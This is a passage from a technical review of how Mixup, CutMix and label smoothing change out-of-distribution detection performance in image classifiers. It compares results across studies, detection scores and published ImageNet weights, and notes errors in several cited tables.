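| 0.2 | 86.48% | 87.11% | 83.93% | 86.68% |
| 1 | 84.70% | 86.27% | 82.45% | 86.30% |
| 10 | 81.82% | 82.04% | 81.58% | 85.89% |

At α = 1, Mixup lowers AUROC by 2.3 points and no longer improves accuracy. At α = 10, it lowers AUROC by 5.2 points, but accuracy also drops by more than four points, so underfitting may cause part of the AUROC loss. Underfitting cannot explain all of the loss, because CutMix at α = 10 lowers AUROC slightly more while its accuracy stays within half a point of plain training.

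On the CIFAR sets, Xiong and colleagues tested Mixup only in combination with CutMix. For a network trained on CIFAR-100, the combination lowered AUROC from 81.05% to 77.57% on near-OOD images and from 79.67% to 72.68% on far-OOD images, while raising accuracy from 77.25% to 79.69%. Heavy augmentation alone does not explain these losses, because TrivialAugment, which also augments heavily, raised AUROC on both groups. Its gain on CIFAR-10 exceeded four points.

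In the paper's main-text table of Mixup repairs on ImageNet200, the row for Mixup mistakenly contains the label-smoothing results (an AUROC of 84.00% and an accuracy of 86.87%). The correct average AUROC for the combination is 85.09%, so the loss is 1.9 points, not the 3.0 implied by the table. A table in the supplement repeats the error.

For CIFAR-10, two tables in the supplement report the same two sets of figures but swap which set belongs to label smoothing and which to Mixup. One set averages 86.64% and the other 84.09%, compared with 89.31% for plain training. The higher set is probably Mixup's, because a third table labels it that way and it comes with the larger gain in accuracy, as Mixup does on CIFAR-100. Either way, the combination harms detection, by 2.7 points if the higher set is Mixup's and by 5.2 if the lower one is.

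### CutMix and mixing in the feature space

CutMix blends labels as Mixup does, yet the paper that introduced it reports a large improvement in detection. In *CutMix*, Yun, Han and colleagues (2019) trained PyramidNet-200, a very deep relative of ResNet whose layers widen gradually, on CIFAR-100. They applied Hendrycks and Gimpel's confidence threshold and averaged the results over seven OOD sets, including Tiny ImageNet, LSUN's scene photographs, uniform noise and Gaussian noise. They also tried Cutout, which blanks out a square of the image and leaves the label unchanged.

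| Training on CIFAR-100 | AUROC | OOD images rejected when 95% of ID images pass |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 87.3% | 26.3% |
| Mixup | 49.3% | 11.8% |
| Cutout | 68.7% | 18.8% |
| CutMix | 94.4% | 69.0% |

A loss of 38 points is far larger than in the other studies. An average below 50% means that on at least one OOD set the Mixup network was more confident about the unfamiliar images than about the familiar ones. The noise sets may explain this, because a network tends to give all noise images similar scores, which can push AUROC close to 0% or 100%. For example, 0% on the two noise sets and 69% on the other five would average 49.3%. Thulasidasan and colleagues obtained 96% on Gaussian noise, so if this explanation is right, the two Mixup networks scored noise in opposite ways.

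The Cutout row is hard to reconcile with the explanation that blended labels harm detection. Cutout keeps one-hot labels and still loses 18.6 points, while CutMix blends them and gains 7.1. Random erasing, which is much the same operation as Cutout, hardly changed detection in the ImageNet200 experiment.

CutMix's gain also did not carry over to other networks. CutMix lost 4.6 points on ImageNet200. When Pinto and colleagues tested it on their two architectures, AUROC rose in six comparisons with plain training and fell in six. CutMix improved the detection of house numbers by 5.5 points on the WideResNet and 2.9 on the ResNet-50 when the training set was CIFAR-100, but worsened it by 3.8 and 10.2 points when the training set was CIFAR-10.

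More elaborate forms of mixing have also produced favourable results. *AlignMixup* (2021) describes a method that blends feature maps as well as pixels. Before blending two feature maps, the method matches positions in one to positions in the other, so that corresponding parts are mixed. The experiment used a variant of ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, with the maximum class probability as the detection score.

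| Training on CIFAR-100 | AUROC, LSUN | AUROC, iSUN | AUROC, Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 47.1% | 72.3% | 64.8% |
| Mixup | 59.3% | 63.0% | 62.8% |
| CutMix | 63.1% | 76.3% | 84.3% |
| AlignMixup | 79.9% | 83.2% | 85.0% |

AlignMixup beat plain training on every set, by between 11 and 33 points, but the plain baseline was weak. It did worse than chance on LSUN. On Tiny ImageNet it reached 64.8%, whereas the plain CIFAR-100 networks of Pinto and colleagues reached 80% and 81% (possibly on differently cropped images). AlignMixup's 85.0% on Tiny ImageNet is therefore about 20 points above its own baseline but only about 4 or 5 points above those networks.

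Training time may also explain some of the gap. AlignMixup reached its best accuracy after 2,000 passes through the training data, while the methods that mix pixels did best after 300.

*AlignMixup* describes ordinary Mixup as worse than plain training. That is true for iSUN and Tiny ImageNet but not for LSUN, where Mixup gained 12 points. Averaged over the three datasets, the two are nearly equal, at 61.7% for Mixup and 61.4% for plain training.

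Venkataramanan, Kijak and colleagues (2023), in *Embedding Space Interpolation Beyond Mini-Batch, Beyond Pairs and Beyond Examples*, extended feature mixing with a method called MultiMix. For each batch, MultiMix randomly picks, with equal probability, either ordinary Mixup or a procedure that creates a thousand blends, each a randomly weighted average of the feature vectors of all 128 images. They report improvements over earlier mixing methods on tasks including OOD detection.

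An earlier version of the MultiMix work, *Teach me how to Interpolate a Myriad of Embeddings* (2022), takes its figures for plain training, Mixup, CutMix and AlignMixup unchanged from the AlignMixup experiment. The MultiMix results are therefore not a second, independent comparison with plain training, and MultiMix's improvement is over the same weak baseline.

To assess manifold intrusion, in which blends collide with real images of another class, Venkataramanan and colleagues measured the average distance from a blend's feature vector to that of the nearest real image of a class outside the blend. It was 0.46 for ordinary Mixup and 0.45 for AlignMixup, so collisions are unlikely to explain why AlignMixup detected OOD images so much better.

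### Why the results disagree

The table sets out the results for Mixup alone, averaged over OOD sets except in the first row.

| Study | Training set | Network | Score for the Mixup network | Change in AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thulasidasan and colleagues | STL-10 | VGG-16 | MSP | +2.7 on photographs, +22.7 on noise |
| Pinto and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | WideResNet, ResNet-50 | Entropy | −4.6 |
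| Pinto and colleagues | CIFAR-100 | WideResNet, ResNet-50 | Entropy | −2.0 |
| Pinto and colleagues | ImageNet | ResNet-50 | Entropy | −0.4 |
| Xiong and colleagues | ImageNet200 | ResNet-18 | Maximum logit | −0.5 |
| Yun and colleagues | CIFAR-100 | PyramidNet-200 | MSP | −38.0 |
| *AlignMixup* | CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 variant | MSP | +0.3 |

The results of Pinto and of Xiong deserve the most weight, because both teams averaged each result over several training runs and their networks trained without Mixup were of ordinary quality. Their results suggest that Mixup, at the small values of α that work well for classification accuracy, lowers detection performance by a few points on the CIFAR datasets and hardly at all on ImageNet and its subset.

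A larger α probably makes detection worse, but it does not explain why one experiment finds a small gain and another a loss of 38 points. Thulasidasan and Pinto used similar values, 0.4 and 0.3, yet detection improved in one study and worsened in the other. When Yun and colleagues raised α from 0.5 to 1, detection performance on ImageNet200 fell by only 2.3 points.

The choice of OOD images matters more. In the AlignMixup experiment, the same Mixup network gained 12 points on LSUN and lost 9 on iSUN, although both are collections of scene photographs. The WideResNet that Pinto and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 lost 8.5 points on house numbers but only 2.4 on Tiny ImageNet. A study that uses two or three OOD sets could therefore easily have produced different results with others.

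Mixup's effect also depends on how well the plain network did on a set. Its clearest gains were on noise and LSUN, where the plain network scored 73% and 47% respectively. One of its largest losses came where the plain network scored 96%. This is partly because scores near chance have little room to fall and scores near 100% have little room to rise. Still, a gain over a poor baseline is a poor guide to how Mixup will affect a good detector.

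Mixup's effect depends on the architecture, even when everything else is fixed. When Pinto and colleagues trained on CIFAR-100 and tested on house numbers, Mixup lowered AUROC by 1.0 point for a WideResNet and 5.6 points for a ResNet-50. They also trained networks on CIFAR-10 with a random choice between Mixup and CutMix at each step. This lowered the WideResNet's AUROC on house numbers from 96.00% to 83.46% but raised the ResNet-50's slightly, from 93.20% to 93.39%. The STL-10 comparison's gain of 2.7 points on photographs is small compared with these differences between architectures, and nobody has repeated that comparison with a second architecture.

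Tuning for accuracy may also have hurt detection. Pinto and colleagues chose α by accuracy on held-out images. They argued against using OOD data to choose it, because a developer does not know in advance what unfamiliar inputs will turn up. Their result is therefore a fair estimate of what a developer would get, but not of the best that Mixup can do. For the WideResNet on CIFAR-10, held-out accuracy varied by less than 0.1 points between α = 0.3 and α = 1, so it gave almost no basis for choosing between them. On ImageNet200, detection fell by 1.8 points between α = 0.2 and α = 1, but α = 0.2 was also more accurate, so tuning for accuracy would not have hurt detection.

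Thulasidasan, Yun and the AlignMixup experiment all used the top-class probability, so the detection score cannot explain why their results disagree. It may explain why Pinto and colleagues and Xiong and colleagues got different results when they used Mixup and CutMix together. Choosing at random between the two methods raised AUROC in nine of the twelve comparisons by Pinto and colleagues, whereas the combination lowered it on all three datasets for which Xiong and colleagues tested it. The two studies used different scores, as well as different networks and training schedules. Xiong and colleagues used the maximum logit, which usually ranks images much as energy does. Pinto and colleagues had dropped an energy-type score for Mixup because it made the results worse.

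## The same networks under different detection scores

The studies compared so far differ in their networks, training schedules and OOD images as well as in their scores. To isolate the effect of the score, researchers have to train a network with and without Mixup and score both versions in several ways. Xiong and colleagues did this on three datasets, and *Uncertainty Estimation via Hyperspherical Confidence Mapping* did it on CIFAR-10. In both studies, Mixup made detection worse with the scores based on logits, while detection with KNN, which uses only the features, worsened much less or improved.

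### Maximum logit against nearest neighbours

Xiong and colleagues scored their networks with KNN as well as the maximum logit. In the table, "mixed" means Mixup and CutMix together. Each cell gives the AUROC after plain training, then after mixed training.

| Training set | OOD images | Maximum logit, plain → mixed | KNN, plain → mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Near | 87.52% → 84.39% | 90.64% → 91.58% |
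| CIFAR-10 | Far | 91.10% → 88.89% | 92.96% → 94.33% |
| CIFAR-100 | Near | 81.05% → 77.57% | 80.18% → 78.99% |
| CIFAR-100 | Far | 79.67% → 72.68% | 82.40% → 83.08% |
| ImageNet200 | Near | 82.90% → 81.48% | 81.59% → 80.98% |
| ImageNet200 | Far | 91.11% → 88.70% | 91.49% → 90.17% |

The maximum logit lost 1.4 to 7.0 points in every row, while KNN gained in three rows and never lost more than 1.3 points. This difference is enough to change which score a developer should pick. On near-OOD images for CIFAR-100, the maximum logit beats KNN by 0.9 points after plain training but trails it by 1.4 after mixed training. On far-OOD images, mixed training widens KNN's lead from 2.7 points to 10.4.

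The supplement labels two sets of CIFAR-10 results inconsistently, so the CIFAR-10 rows may use the wrong set for Mixup. If the other set is the right one, the maximum logit lost about 5 points on both near-OOD and far-OOD images, while KNN lost 0.6 on near-OOD images and gained 0.2 on far-OOD images. KNN would then no longer clearly gain from mixing, but it would still hold up far better than the maximum logit.

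Much of the contrast may also come from CutMix. The team tested Mixup alone only on ImageNet200, where the choice of score hardly mattered. Averaged over near and far sets, the maximum logit lost 0.5 points and KNN lost 0.4 with Mixup alone, compared with 4.6 and 1.4 points with CutMix alone.

Mixed training also affects KNN much as augmentations that leave the labels unchanged do. On CIFAR-10, mixed training raised KNN's average AUROC by 1.2 points, random erasing by 0.8 and TrivialAugment by 2.0. On ImageNet200, mixed training lowered it by 1.0 point and the other two by 0.8 each. The exception is near-OOD detection on CIFAR-100, where KNN lost 1.2 points with mixed training and 1.3 with label smoothing, but at most 0.3 with random erasing or TrivialAugment. Softened labels seem to have harmed the features themselves in that case.

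### Scores that combine logits and features

For ImageNet200, Xiong and colleagues added the energy score, GEN, ViM and NNGuide. GEN is a generalised entropy of the predicted probabilities that reacts more strongly than ordinary entropy to small probabilities on classes other than the predicted one. ViM is the energy score minus a penalty for the part of the feature vector that lies outside the main directions of the training features. NNGuide multiplies the energy score by the feature vector's similarity to its nearest training examples, weighting each example by its own energy score.

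The figures are AUROCs averaged over near and far sets.

| Score | Computed from | Plain | Mixup and CutMix | Label smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEN | Probabilities | 87.49% | 86.09% | 85.41% |
| Maximum logit | Logits | 87.01% | 85.09% | 84.00% |
| Energy | Logits | 86.68% | 84.06% | 82.15% |
| ViM | Logits and features | 86.98% | 84.52% | 83.31% |
| NNGuide | Logits and features | 87.83% | 78.43% | 71.48% |
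| KNN | Features | 86.54% | 85.58% | 86.26% |

Adding feature information to a logit score does not protect it from the effects of mixed training. ViM lost almost as much as energy, and NNGuide went from the best score after plain training to the worst after mixed training. NNGuide lost 9.4 points, far more than energy (2.6) or KNN (1.0), the two scores it most resembles. This may be partly because NNGuide uses energy twice, as a factor and in the weights on the training examples, but the experiment does not isolate that effect.

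### Eleven detectors on CIFAR-10

*Uncertainty Estimation via Hyperspherical Confidence Mapping* introduces a detector of its own, HCM, and compares it with ten others on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. An appendix repeats the comparison with Mixup. Several of the detectors are new here:

- ODIN divides the logits by a high temperature and slightly alters the image to raise its confidence before taking the top probability.
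- An ensemble averages the predictions of several separately trained networks.
- fDBD measures how far the feature vector lies from the boundaries between classes.
- NCI measures how closely the feature vector lines up with the last-layer weights of the predicted class.

The AUROCs are averages over two near-OOD and four far-OOD sets.

| Detector | Plain | Mixup | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 88.05% | 84.44% | −3.61 |
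| ODIN | 87.30% | 66.35% | −20.95 |
| Energy | 88.74% | 73.40% | −15.34 |
| Dropout at test time | 88.40% | 86.61% | −1.79 |
| Ensemble | 90.20% | 91.16% | +0.96 |
| ViM | 88.41% | 88.67% | +0.26 |
| Mahalanobis | 89.55% | 91.31% | +1.76 |
| KNN | 91.08% | 92.81% | +1.73 |
| NCI | 90.49% | 82.04% | −8.45 |
| fDBD | 76.30% | 20.49% | −55.81 |
| HCM | 85.04% | 90.30% | +5.26 |

The KNN row corrects an arithmetic error in the paper, which reports averages of 91.26% and 93.80%, a gain of 2.54 points. The paper's figures for the six OOD sets actually average 91.08% and 92.81%. KNN improved on all six sets.

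Energy and ODIN did worst on house numbers. Energy fell from 85.4% to 55.4%, barely better than chance. ODIN fell from 82.4% to 39.1%, which means it usually ranked a house number as more familiar than a CIFAR-10 picture.

MSP fell much less than energy, although both use the same logits. One reason could be that a drop shared by all the logits lowers the energy score but cancels in the softmax. However, a shared drop can't explain ODIN's result. At the high temperatures it normally uses, ODIN ranks images roughly by the gap between the top logit and the average logit, so a shared drop would cancel there too. Mixup must therefore also have changed the gaps between logits. MSP may be less sensitive to the gap with the average because it depends mainly on the gaps between the top logit and the next largest ones.

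Pinto and colleagues also found that the Dempster-Shafer score, which is equivalent to energy, hurt detection with their Mixup networks, so they used entropy for those. They give no figures for this, but it agrees with the other two comparisons, in which energy lost more than a score based on probabilities. On CIFAR-10, energy lost 15.3 points and MSP lost 3.6. On ImageNet200, energy lost 2.6 and GEN lost 1.4.

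The size of the losses in the HCM comparison is less trustworthy than their direction. Energy fell by 15 points there, whereas the maximum logit, which usually ranks images similarly, fell by only 2.7 on CIFAR-10 in Xiong and colleagues' experiment, even with CutMix added. The HCM experiments used both ordinary pairs and blends of 20 images, and the paper does not specify which kind was used to train the networks for the other detectors. Blending 20 images is a much stronger intervention than the usual Mixup.

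Two other results need caution. The paper reports that Mixup raised the FPR95 of MSP from 37% to 78%. But its FPR95 figures for MSP after plain training match those published by the OpenOOD team to two decimals on all six sets, while its AUROCs do not, so the 37% and 78% seem to come from different groups of networks. The fDBD result is also suspicious, because an AUROC of 20% means that the score ranked unfamiliar images as more familiar about four times in five. Even after plain training, fDBD scored 94% on handwritten digits and only 57% on textures, so a fault in the implementation is possible.

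### Why HCM gains from blends

HCM replaces the usual output layer. It treats a label as an arrow with a length R and a direction d, where d has length one, and trains the network to predict the two separately. Nothing forces the predicted direction to have length exactly one, and the detector uses the deviation as its measure of uncertainty:

u(x) = R̂ · | ‖d̂‖ − 1 |

Suppose the network cannot determine whether a picture shows a bird or a truck. The directions for the two classes are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the prediction with the lowest average squared error is halfway between them, at (0.5, 0.5). Its length is 0.71, so with R̂ = 1 the uncertainty is 0.29. A confident prediction of (1, 0) has an uncertainty of zero.

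*Uncertainty Estimation via Hyperspherical Confidence Mapping* argues that one-hot labels push predictions too firmly towards single classes, which limits how well HCM can represent uncertainty. Blended labels provide targets between the classes, which the paper argues lead to lengths below one and so to a more faithful measure of uncertainty.

The argument works only if the network learns the blended label itself as its direction, without rescaling it to length one, or if it fits the blends imperfectly. A label of 0.7 bird and 0.3 truck has a length R of 0.76, but its direction, (0.92, 0.39), has length one by definition. A network that fitted this label perfectly would therefore show no uncertainty.

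The gain is probably real but smaller than the 6.38 points reported in the paper's text. The accompanying table gives 5.26, and another table implies 4.47. HCM's inventors also ran these tests themselves. After plain training, HCM was the second-worst of the eleven detectors, so it had a lot of room to improve, and with Mixup it still ranked behind KNN, Mahalanobis and the ensemble. The paper calls the improvement a structural advantage of HCM, but those three detectors also gained from Mixup.

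### Why feature distances can survive

Apart from the offset, a logit is the product of the length of the class's weight vector, the length of the feature vector, and the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. Mixup limits the gaps between logits, and a network can stay within that limit by shortening its weights or features without changing the features' directions. This would not change the KNN score, because KNN ignores both lengths.

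In an invented example, the weight vector has length 1. A familiar image has a feature vector of length 10 at 20° to the weight vector, and an unfamiliar image has one of length 8 at 50°. Their logits are 9.4 and 5.1. If Mixup halves the length of the familiar image's vector and leaves the other unchanged, the logits become 4.7 and 5.1, so the maximum logit wrongly ranks the unfamiliar image as more familiar. The KNN distance depends only on angles. If the nearest training example is 10° from the familiar image and 40° from the unfamiliar one, the distances are 0.17 and 0.68 before and after the halving.

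Features also contain information that the logits lack. A ResNet-18 has 512 features in its last hidden layer but only ten logits on CIFAR-10, and those logits depend on at most ten independent directions in feature space. An unfamiliar image may differ from the training images in the remaining directions, and KNN can detect this even if the logits look normal.

An experiment by Xiong and colleagues supports the idea that much of the damage is in the last layer. When they retrained that layer without the augmentations and kept the features fixed, the maximum logit regained some or all of its lost detection performance.

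Some detection scores depend heavily on the length of the feature vector, while others work well without it. In *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Park, Jung and colleagues (2026) scaled feature vectors to length one before computing the outputs. On ImageNet200, this cut the energy score's AUROC from 87.5% to 64.9%, which they attribute to the loss of useful information in the length. MSP stayed at about 87.5% under the same treatment, and KNN, which always discards length, reached 88.5%.

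Park and colleagues did not compare networks trained with and without Mixup. Their detector measures how sharply the energy function curves around an image's features. This curvature is zero when one class has all the probability and grows as the probabilities spread out. If Mixup spreads the probabilities on familiar images, it could weaken this detector too, but nobody has tested that.

Using features gives a detection score only limited protection from mixup. Mixup trains the whole network, so it can also change the directions of the features. This may have happened on CIFAR-100, where KNN got worse at detecting near-OOD images. Some feature scores also depend on the last layer's weights, including NCI and fDBD, the two feature scores whose performance fell in the HCM comparison.

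Mahalanobis distance has a separate weakness. Pinto and colleagues found that their version was very competitive on CIFAR-10 but performed very poorly on CIFAR-100. The results were also sensitive to how they stabilised the large matrix inversions, and they saw no clear way to choose the settings. The number of images per class probably explains the difference. Their formula uses a separate covariance matrix for each class. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, but CIFAR-100 has only 500, fewer than the 640 features of their WideResNet, so its matrices cannot be inverted without stabilisation. KNN avoids this problem because it does not invert a matrix.

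### Direction of effect by score and dataset

The table gives the change in average AUROC, in points, relative to plain training. The first column of results comes from *Uncertainty Estimation via Hyperspherical Confidence Mapping* and the others from Xiong and colleagues. A dash means the study did not report the combination.

| Score | CIFAR-10, Mixup | CIFAR-10, Mixup and CutMix | CIFAR-100, Mixup and CutMix | ImageNet200, Mixup | ImageNet200, Mixup and CutMix |
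|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | Down 3.6 | – | – | – | – |
| GEN | – | – | – | – | Down 1.4 |
| Maximum logit | – | Down 2.7 | Down 5.2 | Down 0.5 | Down 1.9 |
| Energy | Down 15.3 | – | – | – | Down 2.6 |
| ODIN | Down 21.0 | – | – | – | – |
| NNGuide | – | – | – | – | Down 9.4 |
| ViM | Up 0.3 | – | – | – | Down 2.5 |
| NCI | Down 8.4 | – | – | – | – |
| fDBD | Down 55.8 | – | – | – | – |
| Mahalanobis | Up 1.8 | – | – | – | – |
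| KNN | Up 1.7 | Up 1.2 | Down 0.3 (near down 1.2, far up 0.7) | Down 0.4 | Down 1.0 |
| HCM | Up 5.3 | – | – | – | – |

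## Evidence from published ImageNet models

Many developers download an ImageNet classifier that somebody else trained for accuracy, then add a detection score to it. Many of the most accurate published models were trained with Mixup or CutMix, so they show how mixing affects detection at full scale in networks that nobody tuned for detection. But a published recipe usually changes many things at once, so the effect of mixing is hard to isolate.

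### Two sets of weights for one network

Torchvision, PyTorch's image library, offers two sets of weights for several networks. Version 1 (v1) comes from a plain training recipe, and version 2 (v2) comes from a later one that includes Mixup, CutMix and label smoothing. A ResNet-50 reaches 76.18% accuracy on ImageNet with the v1 weights and 80.92% with the v2 weights.

Xiong and colleagues applied the same detection scores to both versions. One of the scores, ASH, removes part of the feature vector's activations and rescales the rest, usually before computing energy. The AUROCs are averages over near and far out-of-distribution sets.

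| Score | v1 | v2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| KNN | 80.64% | 79.91% | −0.73 |
| GEN | 83.31% | 82.46% | −0.85 |
| MSP | 80.63% | 77.01% | −3.62 |
| Maximum logit | 83.02% | 72.84% | −10.18 |
| NNGuide | 86.68% | 65.77% | −20.91 |
| ViM | 82.38% | 57.01% | −25.37 |
| Energy | 82.68% | 52.88% | −29.80 |
| ASH | 83.97% | 53.53% | −30.44 |

Energy and ASH end up barely above chance, while KNN and GEN each lose less than a point, even though GEN uses only the predicted probabilities. The scores that fall sharply are those that depend on the raw size of the logits, including the two that combine logits with features.

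The 20-point gap between maximum logit and energy on v2 is surprising, because the two scores usually rank images alike. The likely reason is the network's low confidence. The energy score equals the maximum logit minus the logarithm of MSP, so it exceeds the maximum logit by more when the network is less confident. Suppose a familiar image has a top logit of 6 and an MSP of 0.5, and an unfamiliar one has a top logit of 5 and an MSP of 0.1. Maximum logit and MSP both correctly rank the familiar image higher, but the energy scores are 6.7 and 7.3, so energy ranks the unfamiliar image higher. In a confident network, the difference between energy and maximum logit is close to zero on most familiar images and seldom matters.

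The v2 network is underconfident on average. Krumpl and colleagues measured its expected calibration error at 41%, against 3.6% for the original ResNet-50. Since the network is right 81% of the time, overconfidence can account for at most 19 of the 41 points, and the rest must be underconfidence.

### What else changed in the recipe

PyTorch's *How to Train State-Of-The-Art Models Using TorchVision’s Latest Primitives* (2021) lists the settings of both recipes for ResNet-50.

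| Setting | Original recipe | New recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Passes through the training data | 90 | 600 |
| Images per batch | 256 | 1,024 |
| Learning rate | 0.1, lowered in steps | 0.5, with a warm-up and a gradual decline |
| Changes to the image | Crops and flips | Also TrivialAugment and random erasing |
| Labels | One-hot | Smoothed with ε = 0.1 |
| Mixing | None | Mixup (α = 0.2) or CutMix (α = 1), chosen at random |
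| Weight decay | 0.0001 | 0.00002, and none on normalisation layers |
| Width of training images, in pixels | 224 | 176 |
| Final weights | From the end of training | A moving average over training |

The new recipe also repeats each image four times with different augmentations.

Mixup contributed little to the v2 network's accuracy. When PyTorch's developers added the training changes one after another, Mixup raised accuracy by 0.12 points, CutMix by 0.28, label smoothing by 0.32 and longer training by 1.8, out of a total gain of 4.7. The developers warn that this sequence oversimplifies how the recipe came about and that the changes interact, so Mixup's share could have been larger or smaller in a different order.

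### Other architectures

Four other networks in the comparison have both sets of weights. The supplement by Xiong and colleagues gives their results with the maximum logit.

| Network | Accuracy, v1 → v2 | AUROC, near | AUROC, far |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.18% → 80.92% | 76.46% → 69.20% | 89.58% → 76.47% |
| ResNeXt-50 | 77.64% → 81.22% | 78.49% → 72.06% | 89.37% → 79.28% |
| WideResNet-50 | 78.50% → 81.64% | 78.69% → 66.56% | 89.02% → 68.32% |
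| RegNet | 80.44% → 82.96% | 78.58% → 72.13% | 88.13% → 78.41% |
| MobileNetV2 | 71.91% → 72.22% | 72.01% → 73.89% | 88.68% → 80.74% |

Far-OOD detection worsened for all five models, by 8 to 21 points. Near-OOD detection worsened for four and improved by 1.9 points for MobileNetV2, a small network designed for phones. MobileNetV2 also gained almost no accuracy from the new weights.

The choice of score matters for the other architectures too. RegNet's AUROC fell from 87.1% to 42.8% with NNGuide, which is worse than chance, but only from 85.1% to 84.2% with GEN. MobileNetV2's AUROC fell by 10 points with energy and 1.6 points with GEN.

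Xiong and colleagues list two transformers, Swin-T and ViT, among the architectures that follow the trend. But their comparison has no v1 weights for either transformer or for ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, so it can't measure a drop for any of the three. On far-OOD images, energy is the weakest of the four scores (energy, maximum logit, MSP and KNN) for both transformers and KNN is the strongest, as with the v2 ResNet-50. For ViT, the AUROC is 79.0% with energy and 90.8% with KNN.

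### Fifty-six versions of ResNet-50

Krumpl and colleagues compared many more recipes while keeping the architecture and training data fixed. They collected 56 ResNet-50 models trained on ImageNet and tested each with 21 detectors on eight OOD sets. These included near and far sets, "extreme" sets such as handwritten digits, and synthetic images that imitate faults such as sensor failures. They tuned detectors with adjustable settings separately for each model, so outdated settings do not explain the poor results.

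Detection first improved with accuracy and then declined. Among models with accuracy up to the plain baseline's 76.19%, the Spearman correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.38. A Spearman correlation compares rankings and runs from −1 to 1. Most of these models had undergone adversarial training, which makes a network more robust to deliberately manipulated images but somewhat less accurate. From the baseline upwards the correlation was −0.082, and over all models it was 0.04.

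The correlation of −0.082 understates the decline. Krumpl and colleagues report it as highly significant, which would be impossible with one observation per model, so they must have counted each combination of model, detector and OOD dataset separately. The large differences between detectors and between OOD datasets then obscure the differences between models. Averaging each model's AUROC over detectors and OOD datasets first gives a correlation of about −0.54 among the 26 models above the baseline.

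Models with similar accuracy can differ widely in how well they detect OOD inputs, so accuracy itself is probably not the cause. The table shows averages over all 21 detectors and eight OOD sets. The plain network in the first row is a control from the adversarial group, trained with a perturbation of zero, which is the same as ordinary training.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC | FPR95 |
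|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain control | 75.90% | 3.5% | 88.90% | 42.27% |
| AugMix | 77.63% | 1.9% | 89.72% | 40.78% |
| RegMixup | 76.69% | 2.9% | 88.14% | 45.87% |
| Mixup | 77.55% | 20.4% | 84.13% | 52.89% |
| CutMix | 78.62% | 18.8% | 79.65% | 58.89% |
| Supervised contrastive | 77.37% | 6.5% | 79.02% | 63.43% |
| timm D | 79.95% | 3.0% | 83.47% | 57.26% |
| Torchvision v2 | 80.92% | 41.3% | 74.33% | 62.90% |

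AugMix blends several distorted copies of the same photograph and keeps its label unchanged. The AugMix model matches the Mixup model in accuracy but beats it by 5.6 points in AUROC, which fits the view that blending labels harms detection. However, the contrastive model, which learned similar features for images of the same class, detects even worse than the Mixup model, although it was trained without blended labels.

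Poor calibration does not explain the ranking either. timm D, a model from another library, is slightly better calibrated than the plain control, but its AUROC is 5.4 points lower. Krumpl and colleagues found little or no correlation between calibration error and detection performance among models trained with augmentations.

### The Mixup and CutMix models by detector

Krumpl and colleagues also report FPR95 for two individual detectors on the plain baseline and three of the other models. The detectors are the maximum logit and ReAct, which caps unusually high activations in the feature vector before computing energy. The maximum logit results use photographs of plants and animals from the iNaturalist collection as OOD images, and the ReAct results appear to use the same set.

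| Model | Maximum logit, FPR95 | ReAct, FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain baseline | 30.62% | 16.75% |
| Mixup | 57.70% | 40.46% |
| CutMix | 70.93% | 58.51% |
| Torchvision v2 | 77.52% | 88.55% |

ReAct is the better detector on the first three models and the worse one on torchvision v2. It relies on a pattern in plainly trained networks, where unfamiliar images produce activations that are lower on average and vary more across features. This pattern changes gradually from the Mixup model to CutMix to v2.

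Mixup hurt detection much more in the published ImageNet model than in the controlled runs on ImageNet200, where α = 0.2 raised the maximum logit's FPR95 on far-OOD images by less than two points. The published model may have been trained with a larger α, since its calibration error is 20%, whereas the ImageNet network that Pinto and colleagues trained at α = 0.1 needed almost no temperature correction. Some of the difference may also be chance, because the published model is a single network.

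The features of these models show why some detectors fail. In the Mixup model, the feature vectors are shorter, less spread out and vary along fewer independent directions than in the baseline. These changes are slightly stronger in the CutMix model. In torchvision v2, the lengths and the spread collapse, and the share of activations close to zero is more than a hundred times as high. Shorter features shrink the logits but not the KNN distances. The loss of independent directions could affect KNN, but Krumpl and colleagues found KNN comparatively stable, along with GRAM, which uses correlations between activations in several layers.

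fDBD was also stable, with an AUROC that averaged only 2.2 points lower across the models than on the baseline. This makes its 56-point drop with Mixup on CIFAR-10, in the comparison of eleven detectors, look even more like the result of a fault in that experiment.

For most models, detectors separate correctly classified ID images from OOD images about ten AUROC points better than they separate misclassified ones. This gap almost disappears in the Mixup and CutMix models. The Mixup model's overall AUROC is about 84%, so its AUROC for each group must be near 84%. A model like AugMix with the usual gap would have an AUROC of about 92% for correctly classified images and 82% for misclassified ones. By this rough estimate, the Mixup model's whole disadvantage comes from images it classifies correctly. Xia and colleagues' analysis of label smoothing predicts a similar pattern.

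Krumpl and colleagues attributed 34% of the variation in AUROC to the category of OOD data, 21% to the pairing of model with detector, 10% to the model alone and 7% to the detector alone. A detector that ranks well on average over many models can therefore do poorly on a particular one. NNGuide is among the best of the 21 detectors on average, but it loses 21 points on the v2 ResNet-50.

### Do better classifiers detect better?

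These results conflict with an influential claim that improving a classifier's accuracy also improves its ability to recognise unfamiliar classes. Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, trained small networks on some of the classes in a dataset and tested them on the others. Accuracy and AUROC had a correlation of 0.95. But the datasets ranged from handwritten digits to Tiny ImageNet, so part of the correlation may exist only because some datasets are easier for both tasks.

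Their evidence from ImageNet does not have that problem. Across several architectures, the correlation was 0.88 when the unfamiliar classes were close in meaning to the training classes and 0.63 when they were more distant. Among ResNets alone, it was at least 0.99.

Vaze and colleagues use calibration to explain why networks that generalise better also detect unfamiliar classes better. Cross-entropy loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities are correct, so a network that generalises better should also be better calibrated, and its low confidence should be a more reliable sign of an unfamiliar class. This reasoning requires training labels that reflect the true probabilities. Smoothed labels do not, so a network that fitted them perfectly would be underconfident. Even perfect calibration on familiar images would not guarantee low confidence on unfamiliar ones.

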